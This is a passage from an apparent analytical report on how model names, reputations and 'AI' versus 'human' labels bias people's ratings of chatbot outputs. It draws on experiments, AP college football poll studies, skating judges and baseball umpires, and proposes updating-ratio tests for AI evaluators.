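Participants spent at least five minutes working with the chatbot on each of three tasks. They tried to reproduce a picture, wrote a message applying for a sales job, and made up funny phrases from sets of letters. The best entry in each task won $10. Before and after the session, participants rated the chatbot's intelligence on a seven-point scale, and its usefulness and ease of use on a five-point scale.

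The descriptions clearly affected first impressions. Before using the chatbot, Oversold participants, who had read a description of a new model, rated its intelligence at 5.46. Undersold participants, who had read a description of an old one, rated it at 4.79, a difference of 0.66 standard deviations. For usefulness and ease of use, the averages were 4.21 and 3.96, a difference of 0.43 standard deviations. Most of the gap in perceived intelligence came from low ratings in the Undersold group. People who read an accurate description gave an average rating of 5.33, which was significantly higher than the Undersold group's but not significantly lower than the Oversold group's.

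Participants probably saw the web page before taking the first survey, as most of the paper implies, although its description of the session gives the opposite order. If the survey had come first, the page could not have influenced the answers, and random assignment alone would produce such a large gap in perceived intelligence only about once in a thousand experiments.

#### Whether the gap survived use

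After the three tasks, Undersold participants thought better of their chatbot than before, and Oversold participants thought worse of theirs. One of Morabito and colleagues' main findings is that the gap narrowed but did not close. They report the changes in each condition, but no average ratings after use and no test of whether the remaining gap could be due to chance.

People revised a model's rating more when its description had been more misleading, lowering it if the page had oversold the model and raising it if the page had undersold it. This is good evidence that they changed their minds, but little evidence about whether the description still had an effect afterward.

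The experiment was probably too small to settle that question. With 54 people per condition, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.54 standard deviations. If using the AI had halved the initial gap in perceived intelligence to 0.33 standard deviations, a comparison of the Oversold and Undersold groups would have had about a 40% chance of detecting the remaining gap. Raising that chance to 80% would have required about 144 people per group.

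Comparing those two groups after use is also difficult because they had used different models. A model can be oversold only if a better one exists to compare it with, so 36 of the 54 Oversold participants used one of the weakest models and none used one of the strongest. In the Undersold group, 36 used one of the strongest and none used one of the weakest. Any difference between the groups' final ratings therefore combines the effect of the description with a real difference in quality that works in the opposite direction. Higher final ratings from the Oversold group would be strong evidence that the description influenced them, but equal ratings would not show that its influence had gone.

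Grouping the same data by description would solve the problem. Fifty-four people read about a top model, 54 about a middling one and 54 about a weak one, and each group used the same mixture of real models. Comparing the groups' ratings after use would isolate the effect of the description, much as in a label swap.

The uneven groups also complicate the paper's findings about behaviour. On the letter task, Oversold participants sent more and shorter messages and submitted text closer to the chatbot's wording. Undersold participants wrote longer messages and built more on the chatbot's suggestions. The researchers attribute these differences to the descriptions, and they may be right, but people might also send many short messages because a weak model keeps giving them bad jokes.

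#### What happened to the work itself

GPT-5 scored each submission from one to five on four criteria. Each step up in the quality of the real model raised the overall score by 0.44 standard deviations, a significant effect. Each step up in the description, from Undersold to accurate or from accurate to Oversold, was associated with a rise of 0.14, which was not significant (p = 0.276). The p-value implies a confidence interval of about −0.1 to 0.4, so the description may still have a moderate effect on quality.

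The scores were also imprecise. On a sample of submissions, their average correlation with human judges' ratings was 0.30. Human judges agreed with one another no better, which is understandable when rating how funny a phrase is. On the picture task, the models hardly differed because the same image generator produced every picture.

This imprecision also weakens the paper's conclusion that the quality of people's work did not predict how their opinion of the chatbot changed, because noisy scores will predict almost anything poorly. Morabito and colleagues found that the change was much more closely related to whether the chatbot had met people's expectations and whether they had grown more confident in using it, with standardised coefficients between 0.36 and 0.50. But whether a chatbot met someone's expectations is that person's own opinion, collected minutes before the final survey, and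 it would be related to their answers in that survey in almost any experiment. The results don't show that people ignored the quality of the outputs, since good outputs are one way of meeting expectations.

#### Impressions, benchmarks and leaderboards

The paper's data don't fully support its title or its claim that "users are still rating the pitch, not the product." Participants gave their general impression of a chatbot rather than scoring individual outputs. They also wrote their own prompts, which the description may have influenced, so they saw different outputs. A label swap rules out both problems by fixing the text before anyone reads it. The web page contained scores as well as a name, so the scores could have accounted for some or all of the page's effect.

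Keeping part of a first impression may also have been reasonable. If the descriptions had been true, they would have contained useful evidence from thousands of arena votes, and participants had no reason to suspect them. In the earlier example, a reputation deserved as much weight as four outputs. If each of the three tasks counts as one output, a sensible user should keep four-sevenths of the initial opinion. The 0.67-point gap in perceived intelligence would then shrink to 0.38 points, rather than disappear, even if both groups had seen equally good work. The researchers didn't compare people's final opinions with a benchmark of this kind, so they couldn't calculate an updating ratio or show that anybody revised too little.

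Morabito and colleagues also argue that the votes behind public leaderboards "measure expectation management at least as much as the model itself". However, Chatbot Arena's ranking counts only votes on anonymous models, and participants in the experiment did not vote this way or compare two models. High expectations of AI in general would affect both answers in an arena comparison equally, so they would cancel out unless a voter chose "both are bad". Expectations about a particular model could affect the ranking only if voters recognised its style, a possibility Morabito and colleagues raise as a question for future work.

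The findings apply more directly to satisfaction surveys, feedback buttons inside a product and trials in which staff know which assistant they are testing. The researchers recommend hiding the model's identity in these settings or measuring people's expectations beforehand. They also cite an experiment by Sun, Dillion and colleagues (2026) in which hints about expected quality biased the judgments of both people and language models.

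The experiment has two limits as evidence about company reputation. Every false description was of a model from the same family as the real one, so the experiment tested beliefs about old and new versions, not about Anthropic and OpenAI. The researchers also didn't ask what participants already thought of GPT-5 or Claude. They asked only how often participants used chatbots and how comfortable they were with them, and neither changed the effect of the description. Opinions formed over years of use might be harder to shift than an impression from a web page participants had just read.

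### A chatbot introduced as American or Chinese

Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, tested the effect of a chatbot's country of origin, a label that many people have feelings about. They recruited American adults matched to the population by age, sex and ethnicity, and included 403 in the analysis. Each participant debated a chatbot for three rounds about whether some government surveillance is necessary or whether social media makes people stupid. The researchers introduced the chatbot to half the participants as "DiscoveryAI", from a new American company, and to the others as "ZhengheAI", from a new Chinese one. Both were OpenAI's GPT-4o, instructed to argue against the participant's view.

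The chatbot was persuasive under both names. On a scale where 100 means full agreement with the chatbot's side, participants' average rose from 25 to 36. The supposed nationality made no significant difference to this change, and an equivalence test ruled out effects larger than 0.28 standard deviations. Participants also conceded points about equally often under both names, and only 10 of their 1,209 messages insulted the chatbot or its origin.

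Before the debate, the label did lower people's faith in the Chinese chatbot's goodwill and honesty, by 0.26 standard deviations, but they expected it to be just as competent. The researchers suggest that people treated the chatbot as a tool and judged its arguments separately from its origin. They measured trust only once, so it isn't clear whether the difference disappeared during the conversation.

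Changing one's mind about surveillance is different from scoring an answer. A rater can find an argument convincing and still give it a low mark because of who made it. The nearest thing to a rating in this experiment was a set of questions after the debate about how objective the chatbot had been. Nationality made no significant difference to these answers either, although the equivalence test narrowly failed to rule out an effect of 0.28. The names were invented, so neither company had a record on which to base a reputation, and the experiment tested attitudes to a country instead. Its results are also compatible with an effect of 0.2, which could change the order of two closely matched models.

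The experiment also illustrates the risk of excluding people who fail a check. Liu and colleagues had planned to drop anyone who couldn't recall the chatbot's name or country, and they dropped 40 of 443 participants. The rest wrote three messages each, 543 to the American chatbot and 666 to the Chinese one, so 181 people remained in the American group and 222 in the Chinese group. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about once in 24 experiments, so more people may have failed the check in the American group, perhaps because an American origin was less memorable. This may not have affected the result, but an analysis of everyone who took part would show whether it did.

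### Why "AI" and "human" labels answer a different question

In another common experiment, people see a text labeled "written by AI" or "written by a human". Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2025) ran one of these, and Morabito and colleagues cite it as evidence that people give lower ratings to content labeled as AI-generated, whatever its quality. Labels may not distort evaluations of AI models in the same way.

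In most such evaluations, however, raters know that every output came from an AI model. If they mark down anything written by AI, every model loses the same number of points, so the comparison between them doesn't change. Admiration for a company also makes no difference when both outputs come from that company's models. But a preference for one AI company over another does affect comparisons between their models, and an experiment with "AI" and "human" labels can't measure that preference.

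People may also have different reasons for the two kinds of judgment. A reader may value a condolence letter less after learning that a chatbot wrote it, because part of a letter's worth is that somebody took the trouble to write it. The lower rating then arguably reflects a fact about the letter, not a mistake about its prose. Scoring the same paragraph of tax advice lower because the label names Google instead of OpenAI is much harder to defend if the rater's job is to judge the paragraph.

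The "AI" label does matter when an evaluation includes human work, as when a company wants to know whether its model writes better summaries than its staff. If raters penalize work labeled "AI", the model's scores would drop but the staff's would not. The right way to measure this penalty would be to swap the "AI" and "human" labels on the same summaries.

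## Testing whether raters revise their opinions too slowly

A label swap measures how much a name adds to a rating at one moment. To test whether people give up an opinion too slowly, economists have tracked how sportswriters rank American college football teams from week to week.

### The football poll and its rule against reputation

Before each season, the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, asks journalists who cover college football to rank the 25 best teams out of more than 100. The journalists update their rankings almost every week until the season ends in January. First place on a ballot is worth 25 points, second place 24 and so on, and the AP ranks the teams by their total points. More than 60 journalists vote in the 2026 poll, according to Great Bend Post's *The Latest* (2026).

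The AP's guidelines for voters include the sentence "Base your vote on performance, not reputation or preseason speculation." According to *Bayesian Social Learning, Conformity, and Stubbornness* (Stone and Zafar, 2010), the AP added it for the 2008 season. An AP official told Stone and Zafar that it was meant to encourage voters to respond to results and didn't signal a change of policy. An evaluator might give a similar instruction to raters who can see a model's name.

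Voters who followed that instruction literally would probably produce worse rankings in September. One game provides little evidence about a team, so an opinion based on its players and recent seasons is still useful. In practice, voters keep much of their earlier opinion. Clemson lost its first game of 2008 by 24 points but received 143 points in the next poll. More than 90 other teams each got fewer, though most of them had won or had lost by less. The voters may have anchored on Clemson's reputation, or they may have been right to give one bad game limited weight. Telling these apart requires calculating how far Clemson should have fallen.

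The poll suits that calculation unusually well. A team plays at most one game between ballots, so a researcher can match each change in its rank to one result. Decades of past scores show how much a result usually reveals about a team. The voters are experienced, and the AP publishes their individual ballots, so a careless voter risks embarrassment. In 2006, the AP removed a voter who had mistaken a win for a loss.

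### How Stone calculated the warranted revision

*Testing Bayesian Updating with the AP Top 25* (Stone, 2008) studied the ballots of 64 voters over the first seven weeks of the 2006 season.

Stone first needed a correct ranking to compare the ballots with. The AP doesn't define what makes a team the best, so he used each voter's own final ranking. By January, a voter has seen every game and is judging by the same personal taste as in September, so Stone could treat each earlier ballot as a forecast of that voter's last one.

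Next, Stone measured how reliable each place on a ballot was. Of the teams that voters put first before the season, 53% finished in the same voter's top six, and none dropped out of the top 25. Of those they put tenth, 23% finished in the top six and 38% dropped out. He calculated these frequencies separately for each week, smoothed them, and used them as the starting beliefs that Bayes' rule requires.

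He then used scores from 1989 onwards to estimate how often teams that finish at different levels beat each other, by how much, and whether at home or away. Bayes' rule combines these figures with the starting beliefs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team has a 60% chance of finishing in the top six. Top-six teams lose a certain kind of game 20% of the time, and weaker teams lose it 50% of the time. If the team loses, its chance of a top-six finish drops to

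$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.2}{0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.5} = 0.375$$

Stone made this calculation for every level at which a team might finish and used the results to work out each team's expected final rank. Ordering the teams by expected rank gave the ranking that the week's games warranted.

Stone's rankings were closer to voters' final ballots than the voters' own updated rankings were. Before a week's games, a voter's ranking of a team was on average 3.73 places from the team's rank on that voter's final ballot. Voters' revisions reduced this distance to 3.61 places, and Stone's reduced it to 3.39.

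Stone had an advantage over the voters, however, because he estimated how reliable each place was from the 2006 season itself, which they couldn't have done in September. When he used only earlier seasons to study the combined poll from 2004 to 2006, his rankings were no more accurate than the real ones. He attributes the poll's accuracy to the pooling of many voters' information, but his loss of hindsight may also be part of why his rankings did no better.

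### Favourites fell too far and outsiders rose too little

The table compares voters' average revisions with Stone's estimates of what the results warranted. The updating ratio is the first divided by the second.

| Result | Actual move | Warranted move | Updating ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss by a team ranked 1–10 | Down 6.7 places | Down 3.4 places | 1.97 |
| Loss by a team ranked 11–25 | Down 4.0 places | Down 4.7 places | 0.85 |
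| Win by a team ranked 11–15 | Up 1.3 places | Up 0.3 places | 4.19 |
| Win by a team ranked 21–25 | Up 2.4 places | Up 4.6 places | 0.51 |

After a defeat, voters moved top-ten teams down almost twice as far as they should have, whereas anchoring on those teams' reputations would have led voters to forgive the loss. Voters underreacted mainly to news about lower-ranked teams. A team near the bottom of the ballot rose only about half as far as it deserved after a win. Losses by those teams are weaker evidence of how voters revise their opinions, because a team in 24th place has almost no room to fall on a ballot of 25.

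Averaging over all teams would have hidden most of this. The overall ratio is 1.10 for losses and 0.88 for wins, so a researcher who looked only at the totals might have concluded that voters followed Bayes' rule fairly closely.

Stone's explanation is salience: people readily notice when a top team loses, but few notice that some places on a ballot are much more reliable than others. Teams that voters put in their preseason top ten had an average expected final rank of 11.5, compared with 25.6 for teams in places 11 to 25 and 28.9 for unranked teams that received votes from somebody else. A voter therefore had good reason to be confident that the third-placed team was better than the thirteenth, but hardly any reason to prefer the thirteenth to the twenty-third. Voters seem to have treated these gaps as equally reliable, so they moved the best teams too easily and the others too reluctantly.

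His other findings fit this account. Voters gave too little weight to home advantage, which is easy to overlook, and raised teams about 1.7 places too far after home wins compared with away wins. They also underreacted to the size of a win over an unranked opponent, but responded about correctly to the size of a win over a ranked one. Stone also looked for the starting beliefs that would have made the voters' behaviour rational. Those beliefs would have had to be weak in weeks when leading teams lost and strong in weeks when they won.

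The finding that voters overreact to losses by top-ten teams is the more secure of the two main results. Stone warns that one of his simplifications could make scores look more informative than they were, which would exaggerate underreaction. That simplification wouldn't create the overreaction, which appeared again in the combined polls of 2004 to 2006. But the number of separate games is small, because the 2,008 losses in the 2006 data come to about 31 per voter, and the voters were mostly reacting to the same ones.

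### Voters who ignored their colleagues

Voters can see the panel's combined ranking before they submit their next ballot. Stone and Zafar used more than 30,000 observations from the 2006 to 2008 seasons to test whether voters relied on it enough. They estimated voters' final ballots more accurately when they included the panel's ranking, so voters could have learned from it.

When a team won and the panel already ranked it well above a voter's own placing, the voter should have raised it about 3 places more than a comparable team. Voters raised it only about 1.5 places more, an updating ratio of about 0.5. When a team in a voter's top 15 won, the voter also gave too little weight to colleagues who ranked it lower. Stone and Zafar call this stubbornness. The benchmark was each voter's own final ranking, so voters were resisting changes they later made themselves.

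This result is less open to the criticism that it relies on hindsight. Stone and Zafar found a similar but somewhat weaker pattern when they estimated starting beliefs from the 2006 and 2007 seasons and tested them on 2008. The abstract of a later version, *Do we follow others when we should outside the lab?* (2014), also concludes that voters appear to undervalue their colleagues' rankings.

Voters came closer to the benchmark after losses than after wins. Stone and Zafar suggest that a loss is clearer evidence and so harder to explain away. They also found signs that voters worried about how others saw them. Newer voters, who had less standing to protect them, followed the panel more closely, while those with more years on the poll were more stubborn about teams their colleagues rated lower.

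### Just beating and just missing the betting line

Both studies depend on the assumption that a voter's final ranking is correct. *Identifying Confirmatory Bias in the Field* (Andrews, Logan and Sinkey, 2012) avoided that assumption by comparing teams with almost identical results.

Andrews and colleagues used the betting line, the winning margin that the betting market predicts. If a team is favoured by 7 points, a win by 8 beats the line and a win by 6 misses it, but the two wins are nearly the same evidence of how good the team is. They found 417 games between 1985 and 2008 that finished within 3.5 points of the line. Teams just above and just below the line had similar win rates, points scored and strength of opponents. A voter who followed Bayes' rule should have treated them almost identically.

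Teams that just beat the line nevertheless gained about 30 more poll points than those that just missed it, equivalent to half the panel moving a team up one place. The effect was no smaller later in the season, when voters had seen more games. Its size is uncertain, because more flexible versions of the analysis gave figures from 81 to 309 points. Andrews and colleagues think those versions fitted chance variation in a small set of games.

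They interpret the gap as confirmatory bias, in which people treat weak evidence as strong when it supports what they already believe. They can't establish that from their sample, because it consists of ranked teams, which voters presumably thought well of. Voters might simply notice whether a team has beaten the line, whatever their opinion of it. A test of confirmatory bias would need to include teams that voters doubted, to find out whether voters were less impressed when those teams narrowly beat the line.

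On either interpretation, the voters overreacted to weak good news, much as people overreacted to the least informative cards in the experiments by Augenblick and colleagues. Overreaction differs from slow revision but can have a similar result. If voters keep finding new reasons to admire a team they already like, its reputation can stay high despite evidence that it is ordinary.

### Does a preseason ranking last until January?

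Stone's method treats each voter's final ranking as the truth. If that ranking still contains some of the voter's August opinion, Stone's warranted revisions are too small and his updating ratios are too high. In the extreme case, if no voter changed their ballot from August to January, Stone would find that no revision had been warranted and that the voters had made no mistakes. He repeated the analysis with the panel's combined final ranking as the truth and got similar results, but combining rankings removes only the biases that voters don't share.

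*Ranking high* (Albrecht, 2009) found that a team's August ranking had little effect on its final ranking, although many fans believe a team that starts high can keep its place just by winning. The study used regression to estimate the effect of August rank among teams with similar records, opponents, performances and prestige in polls from 1994 to 2008. Two otherwise equal teams that began 20 places apart finished about one place apart.

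On this estimate, about 5% of a preseason gap remains. If Stone's final rankings contained that much leftover opinion, a loss would justify a top-ten team falling about 3.6 places instead of 3.4, still far less than the actual 6.7. Even the 5% may not be bias, because a preseason ranking can contain accurate information that the team's results don't reveal.

Albrecht found a much larger advantage for teams in the most prestigious conferences, the leagues that group college teams. These teams finished about four places higher than otherwise equal teams from other conferences. If this is favouritism, it would affect both the first and last ballots, so Stone's method would not detect it. The equivalent in AI would be a lasting preference for a company's name rather than a high opinion of one new model.

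Rudy (2014), in *The Influence of the AP Preseason College Football Poll*, found that when two teams finished the regular season undefeated, the one that had started higher in the poll usually stayed ahead. The main exception was the SEC, a strong conference whose teams tended to outrank others with the same number of losses. This is compatible with Albrecht's small average effect, since an early opinion matters most when the results don't separate two teams. The pattern could also be legitimate, because two undefeated teams may have faced very different opponents, and the preseason favourite may really be better.

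The New York Times' *No, preseason college football polls don't impact the Playoff like you might think* reached the opposite conclusion from the fans. It examined five seasons between 2014 and 2024 and found no convincing case in which preseason rankings had affected a place in the end-of-season playoff. It also compared the final polls of the last four seasons with an average of computer ratings. Of the 50 teams that began unranked and finished in the top 25, voters ranked 36 higher than the computer average and 10 lower.

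The second comparison is weaker than it looks because its 50 teams all had to finish in the voters' top 25, which excludes any team that voters unfairly left off their ballots. Choosing teams that voters rated highly also makes it likely that voters rated them higher than the computers did. The newspaper also counted 25 teams that the computers would have ranked but the voters didn't, 15 of which had started the season ranked. That count is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all the computers' top teams had started ranked, which the article doesn't give.

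But its individual cases agree with Stone's findings. Alabama started 2024 in fifth place and finished ten places lower in the AP poll than in the computer ratings, the largest such gap of any team that year. The article's author, who spent seven seasons as an AP voter, writes that the influence of preseason polls fades after a few weeks.

Another popular belief is that a late loss hurts a team's ranking more than an early one. Logan (2010), in *Econometric tests of American college football's conventional wisdom*, examined 25 years of polls and found no such penalty, according to Ohio State University's *Think College Football Teams Punished For Late Losses?*. Under Bayes' rule, a late loss should generally count for less, because voters' opinions are already based on more games.

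Together, the football studies don't support a general claim that experts cling to reputations. A preseason ranking loses most of its influence within months, and voters drop favourites too far after a loss. The evidence for slow revision mainly concerns lower-ranked teams that win and voters who disagree with their colleagues. None of the researchers assigned reputations at random, so the results show how opinions changed but don't isolate the effect of a famous name.

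Reputation can also influence how people judge an AI's answer more than how they judge a football result, since a rater who admires OpenAI can read a mediocre answer generously, but admiring Ohio State doesn't change the score of its game. Stone and Zafar found that voters were more stubborn after wins, which are more ambiguous than losses. This suggests that AI raters could be slower to change their minds than football voters, though that is only a guess until it is tested on AI raters.

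### How people learn from an AI system's successes and failures

Experiments on AI have mostly examined whether people trust a system after watching it work. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. Participants who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake. Like the voters who punished favourites, they reacted strongly to failures they saw, although the model was unnamed and had no reputation.

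How much people learn from an output also depends on the task. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people expect AI to struggle with the same problems as humans. They therefore infer too much when it fails at something easy for a person or succeeds at something hard. In a field experiment with a parenting-advice chatbot, equally unhelpful answers reduced users' trust more when they were less like the answer a person would expect.

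In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected about 19,000 examples of how people generalise from one answer to another. They found that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to trust them with. People can therefore misjudge where a model will succeed even when their overall opinion of it is reasonable.

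These results are a reason not to use a handful of striking prompts to test whether raters revise enough. A rater who watches a model miscount the letters in a word may lower their opinion of its legal advice, and the evaluator would record a large revision. The same rater might barely react to a subtle legal error, which is much better evidence of how good that advice is. The prompts should be a random sample of the work the rater's opinion is supposed to cover.

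Stone compared each change in football voters' opinions with the change that game results warranted. None of these experiments did the same for AI raters, which would mean following their opinions of a named company's models through a series of blind results. Morabito and colleagues recorded opinions before and after use, but they also had no measure of how much those opinions should have changed.

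### Running the football test on AI raters

Each part of the football poll has a counterpart in an AI evaluation:

| Football poll | AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Preseason rank | The rater's expected score for a named model at launch |
| One game | A batch of outputs, scored without knowing the source |
| Next ballot | A new estimate, after the rater learns which model wrote the batch |
| Final ranking | The model's average score in a large blind test |

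The large blind test improves on football because its raters don't know which model they are scoring. Unless they recognise the model's style, the result doesn't depend on anybody's opinion of the company. The evaluator can also ask a question with a checkable answer, such as "What will this model average over 500 new prompts?" The wording should stay the same throughout, because it can affect how much people revise their opinions.

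Stone had to check that teams weren't improving or declining during the season, since a voter can't be blamed for failing to forecast such a change. He found no significant difference between early and late results among teams of the same final rank. An evaluator can avoid this problem by using the same version of the model for the whole test. If the company updates the model under the same name during the test, raters whose opinions were right before the update may appear too slow to revise them afterward.

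#### Calculating the updating ratio

Suppose a rater expects a new model to average 70, and ten outputs then average 50. With $\tau = 10$ and $\sigma = 20$, as before, the outputs deserve a weight of 0.71, so the warranted estimate is

$$0.714 \times 50 + 0.286 \times 70 = 55.7$$

The rater reports 62, which gives an updating ratio of

$$\frac{70 - 62}{70 - 55.7} = \frac{8}{14.3} = 0.56$$

A rater who followed Bayes' rule would have reached 62 after fewer than three outputs averaging 50, but this rater needed ten. That is within the range Edwards found with coloured chips.

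The rater may have fallen short by giving the outputs too little weight or by being too sure of the reputation. To help separate these explanations, the evaluator can ask raters at the start how far off their expectation might be. The evaluator can then check whether the revision was consistent with the rater's stated confidence, and whether the record of earlier launches justified that confidence.

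The ten scores have to be blind. If the rater could see the name while scoring and, out of admiration, gave the outputs an average of 58 instead of 50, the warranted estimate would be 61.4 and the updating ratio would be 0.93. The rater would appear to have revised their opinion by almost the right amount, because reputation had already raised the scores used as evidence.

A low ratio also doesn't prove that reputation is the cause, since people were slow to revise their opinions about bags of chips, which have no reputation. The evaluator needs a comparison, such as an invented model described as having averaged 70 in earlier tests, with the same uncertainty. If raters' average ratio is 0.56 for both the invented model and a famous company's model, they are slow in general. If it is 0.85 for the invented model and 0.56 for the famous company's, the famous name probably accounts for much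 of the difference. The evaluator should also test good and bad news separately, because admirers of a company might accept good results readily and resist bad ones.

One rater's ratio is very imprecise. If reported estimates vary by 5 points for reasons unrelated to the evidence, a rater whose usual ratio is 0.56 will often produce ratios anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9. Estimating the average ratio to within 0.1 would take about 47 such reports if their errors are independent.

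Averaging the ratios can mislead, because a ratio becomes very large when the warranted revision is close to zero. In the football data, teams ranked 11–15 had a ratio above 4 after wins, but the error was only one place. It is safer to plot each actual revision against the warranted one and fit a straight line through the origin. The slope of that line is the updating ratio, and cases with a small warranted revision have little influence on it.

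#### Checking whether revisions predict errors

Another way to test this is to check whether raters' latest revisions predict their remaining errors, which shouldn't happen if they have used all the available evidence. If estimates are usually still too high after raters lower them, the raters should have lowered them further. The evaluator doesn't need to know how reliable reputations are to run this test. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015) applied the same idea to economic forecasts in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*.

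Let $F_0$ be a rater's estimate before a batch of outputs, $F_1$ the estimate afterwards, and $q$ the model's average in the large blind test. The evaluator collects these figures for many raters and models and fits the line

$$q - F_1 = a + b\,(F_1 - F_0)$$

The left side is the error that remains, and the bracket on the right is the revision. Bayes' rule predicts a slope $b$ of zero. A positive slope means underreaction, and a negative one means overreaction. The constant $a$ absorbs any general tendency to guess too high or too low.

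In the example, the rater's revision was −8. Models with that history average 55.7 in the blind test, so the remaining error averages −6.3, and the slope $b$ is −6.3 divided by −8, or 0.79. If all raters revise by the same fraction of the warranted amount, the updating ratio is $1/(1+b)$, which is again 0.56.

The evaluator should run this test on individual raters' estimates, not on the panel's average. As in the earlier example of pooled ratings, an average can give reputation too much weight even when every rater weighs it correctly. If a hundred raters each saw ten different outputs and followed Bayes' rule exactly, their average would produce a slope of about 0.4, making the panel seem to underreact. In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020) found that individual economic forecasters mostly overreacted to news, while the average of their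 forecasts underreacted.

Careless answers bias the test in the other direction. If a rater means 62 but types 66, the typo makes the revision more positive and the remaining error more negative, which looks like overreaction. If raters' intended revisions typically vary by 8 points and their final estimates contain random slips of 4 points, the slope would fall from 0.79 to 0.43, and the implied updating ratio would rise from 0.56 to 0.70. The evaluator can reduce this bias by asking for the final estimate twice, in different parts of the survey, and using one answer to calculate the revision and the other to calculate the error. In this example, that would lower the implied ratio to 0.61.

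The test needs a large number of models, which is the hardest requirement to meet. Fifty raters who assess four models provide 200 pairs of revisions and errors, but if one model turns out much worse than its reputation, all fifty will be wrong about it in the same direction. The precision of the result then depends more on the number of models than on the number of pairs. Stone dealt with the same problem by treating all reactions to one game as related when he calculated his margins of error. An evaluator with few models could get more surprises by asking raters for separate estimates of each model's performance at coding, translation, legal questions and other tasks. Those estimates would still be partly related, because a model that does worse than expected at one task is likely to do so at others.

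## Choosing the raters: crowd workers, experts or language models

An evaluator who needs ratings of AI outputs can hire experts or crowd workers, who do short online tasks for pay, or use a language model as a judge. Studies have found that each group can react to a label, but they used different tasks and labels, so they don't show which group reacts least. Experience alone doesn't make people quick to give up an opinion, since football voters with more years on the AP poll were more stubborn about teams their colleagues rated lower.

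### Crowd workers

In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) recruited 505 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person read 32 comments on news articles and rated how logical they were, from one to five. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as arguing that a practice must be right because it is traditional. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see all the comments labeled as written by a human, by AI, by a human with AI's help or by AI with a human's help, or to see them without a label. People had actually written all the comments with AI's help.

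The label made little difference to ratings of sound comments, which averaged 3.84. Flawed comments averaged 2.40 without a label, 2.53 with the "AI" label and 3.35 with the "human" label, which closed about two-thirds of the gap between flawed and sound comments. Participants worked faster when the label gave a human the main role, taking about 25 minutes instead of 28, which suggests they checked the arguments less carefully. They were about equally confident under every label, so an evaluator couldn't find the affected ratings by asking people how sure they were.

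If a company's name works the way the "human" label did in the ratings of flawed comments, it will protect bad answers from low ratings more than it raises the ratings of good ones. A label swap that uses only good answers will then miss the effect, so the experimenter should include outputs with known flaws.

The size of the effect is surprising, however. Participants rated unlabeled news comments much like those labeled "AI", although most readers would presumably assume that a person wrote an unlabeled comment.

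Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Label Effects*, found a much smaller difference. They showed 40 people without medical training 12 answers each to health questions. Professionals wrote some of the answers and GPT-4o wrote the others, and each answer was labeled, correctly or falsely, as human or AI. On a five-point scale, trust averaged 3.80 for answers labeled as human and 3.67 for answers labeled as AI. The paper gives the effect size as 0.39 in the text and 0.23 in a table. The smaller figure fits the averages better, since the difference of 0.13 points is about a fifth of a standard deviation. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), a related project with a survey of 142 people and a laboratory study of 40, found the same preference for the human label. But in both projects, people trusted the answers that AI had actually written more than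 the professionals' answers.

Sun and colleagues also tracked participants' eye movements and found that people looked at the label more often when it named a human, and at the answer more often when the label named AI. This finding and the shorter working times in Nahar and colleagues' experiment suggest that people read less closely when they find a label reassuring. However, eye movements can't show that less reading caused the higher ratings.

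Recruiting people who rarely use chatbots may not help, since familiarity with chatbots didn't alter the effect of the descriptions in Morabito and colleagues' experiment. The main reason to use crowd workers is their low price. Nahar and colleagues paid $4 for 32 comments. At the same hourly rate, rating a research report that takes ten minutes to read would cost about $1.50, before the website's fees.

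### Skating judges who knew the skater

Experts can assess a performance directly, so they might rely less on the performer's name. Findlay and Ste-Marie studied this in figure skating, in research that began as the University of Ottawa thesis *The name game*. Judges watched 14 women's short programs. Some judges already knew a given skater and others didn't, so the researchers could compare their marks for the same performance.

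Skaters placed higher with judges who knew them (t = 2.43, p < 0.05). If the test compared each skater's two average placings, the difference was about 0.65 standard deviations. Judges who knew a skater also gave her higher marks for technical merit and artistic impression, but they didn't deduct significantly less for errors and were no better or worse at identifying her jumps and other elements.

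Reputation therefore seems to have influenced how judges valued a performance rather than which errors they noticed. This is a reason to ask expert raters of AI outputs to list specific errors before they give an overall mark. But 14 skaters are too few to rule out a modest effect on error-spotting. Which judges knew which skaters also wasn't random, so part of the difference could be loyalty to skaters from a judge's own region or club.

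### Umpires and star pitchers

Baseball provides a larger test in which every judgment has a correct answer. If a batter doesn't swing at a pitch, the umpire calls it a "strike" if it passed through an imaginary box called the strike zone, and a "ball" if it missed. Cameras in every Major League ballpark record where each pitch went. In *Seeing Stars*, Kim and King (2014) compared these recordings with 756,848 calls that umpires made in the 2008 and 2009 seasons and found that 14.66% of the calls were wrong.

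They measured a pitcher's status by how many times he had been chosen for the All-Star Game, an annual exhibition match between leading players. They then adjusted for the pitch's location, the state of the game, the pitcher's experience and other factors. These are their estimates for an average pitch:

| Umpire's mistake | Pitcher with no All-Star selections | Pitcher with five |
|---|---|---|
| Calling a strike when the pitch missed the zone | 12.8% | 14.9% |
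| Calling a ball when the pitch was in the zone | 18.9% | 17.2% |

Star pitchers gained from both kinds of umpires' mistakes. The false strikes went mainly to stars known for accurate throwing, and fame made no clear difference for stars who often missed the strike zone. If AI raters behave similarly, a company known for its programming tools might get more generous ratings for code than for poetry.

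The effect of a pitcher's fame depended on how close the pitch was for only one of the two mistakes, missed strikes. Umpires missed 52.7% of strikes near the edge of the zone from pitchers with no All-Star selections and 50.5% from those with five. They almost never missed strikes through the middle, whoever threw them. When umpires wrongly called a strike on a pitch outside the zone, fame had about the same effect at any distance. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a name will affect only the close calls.

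### When relying on a name reduces errors

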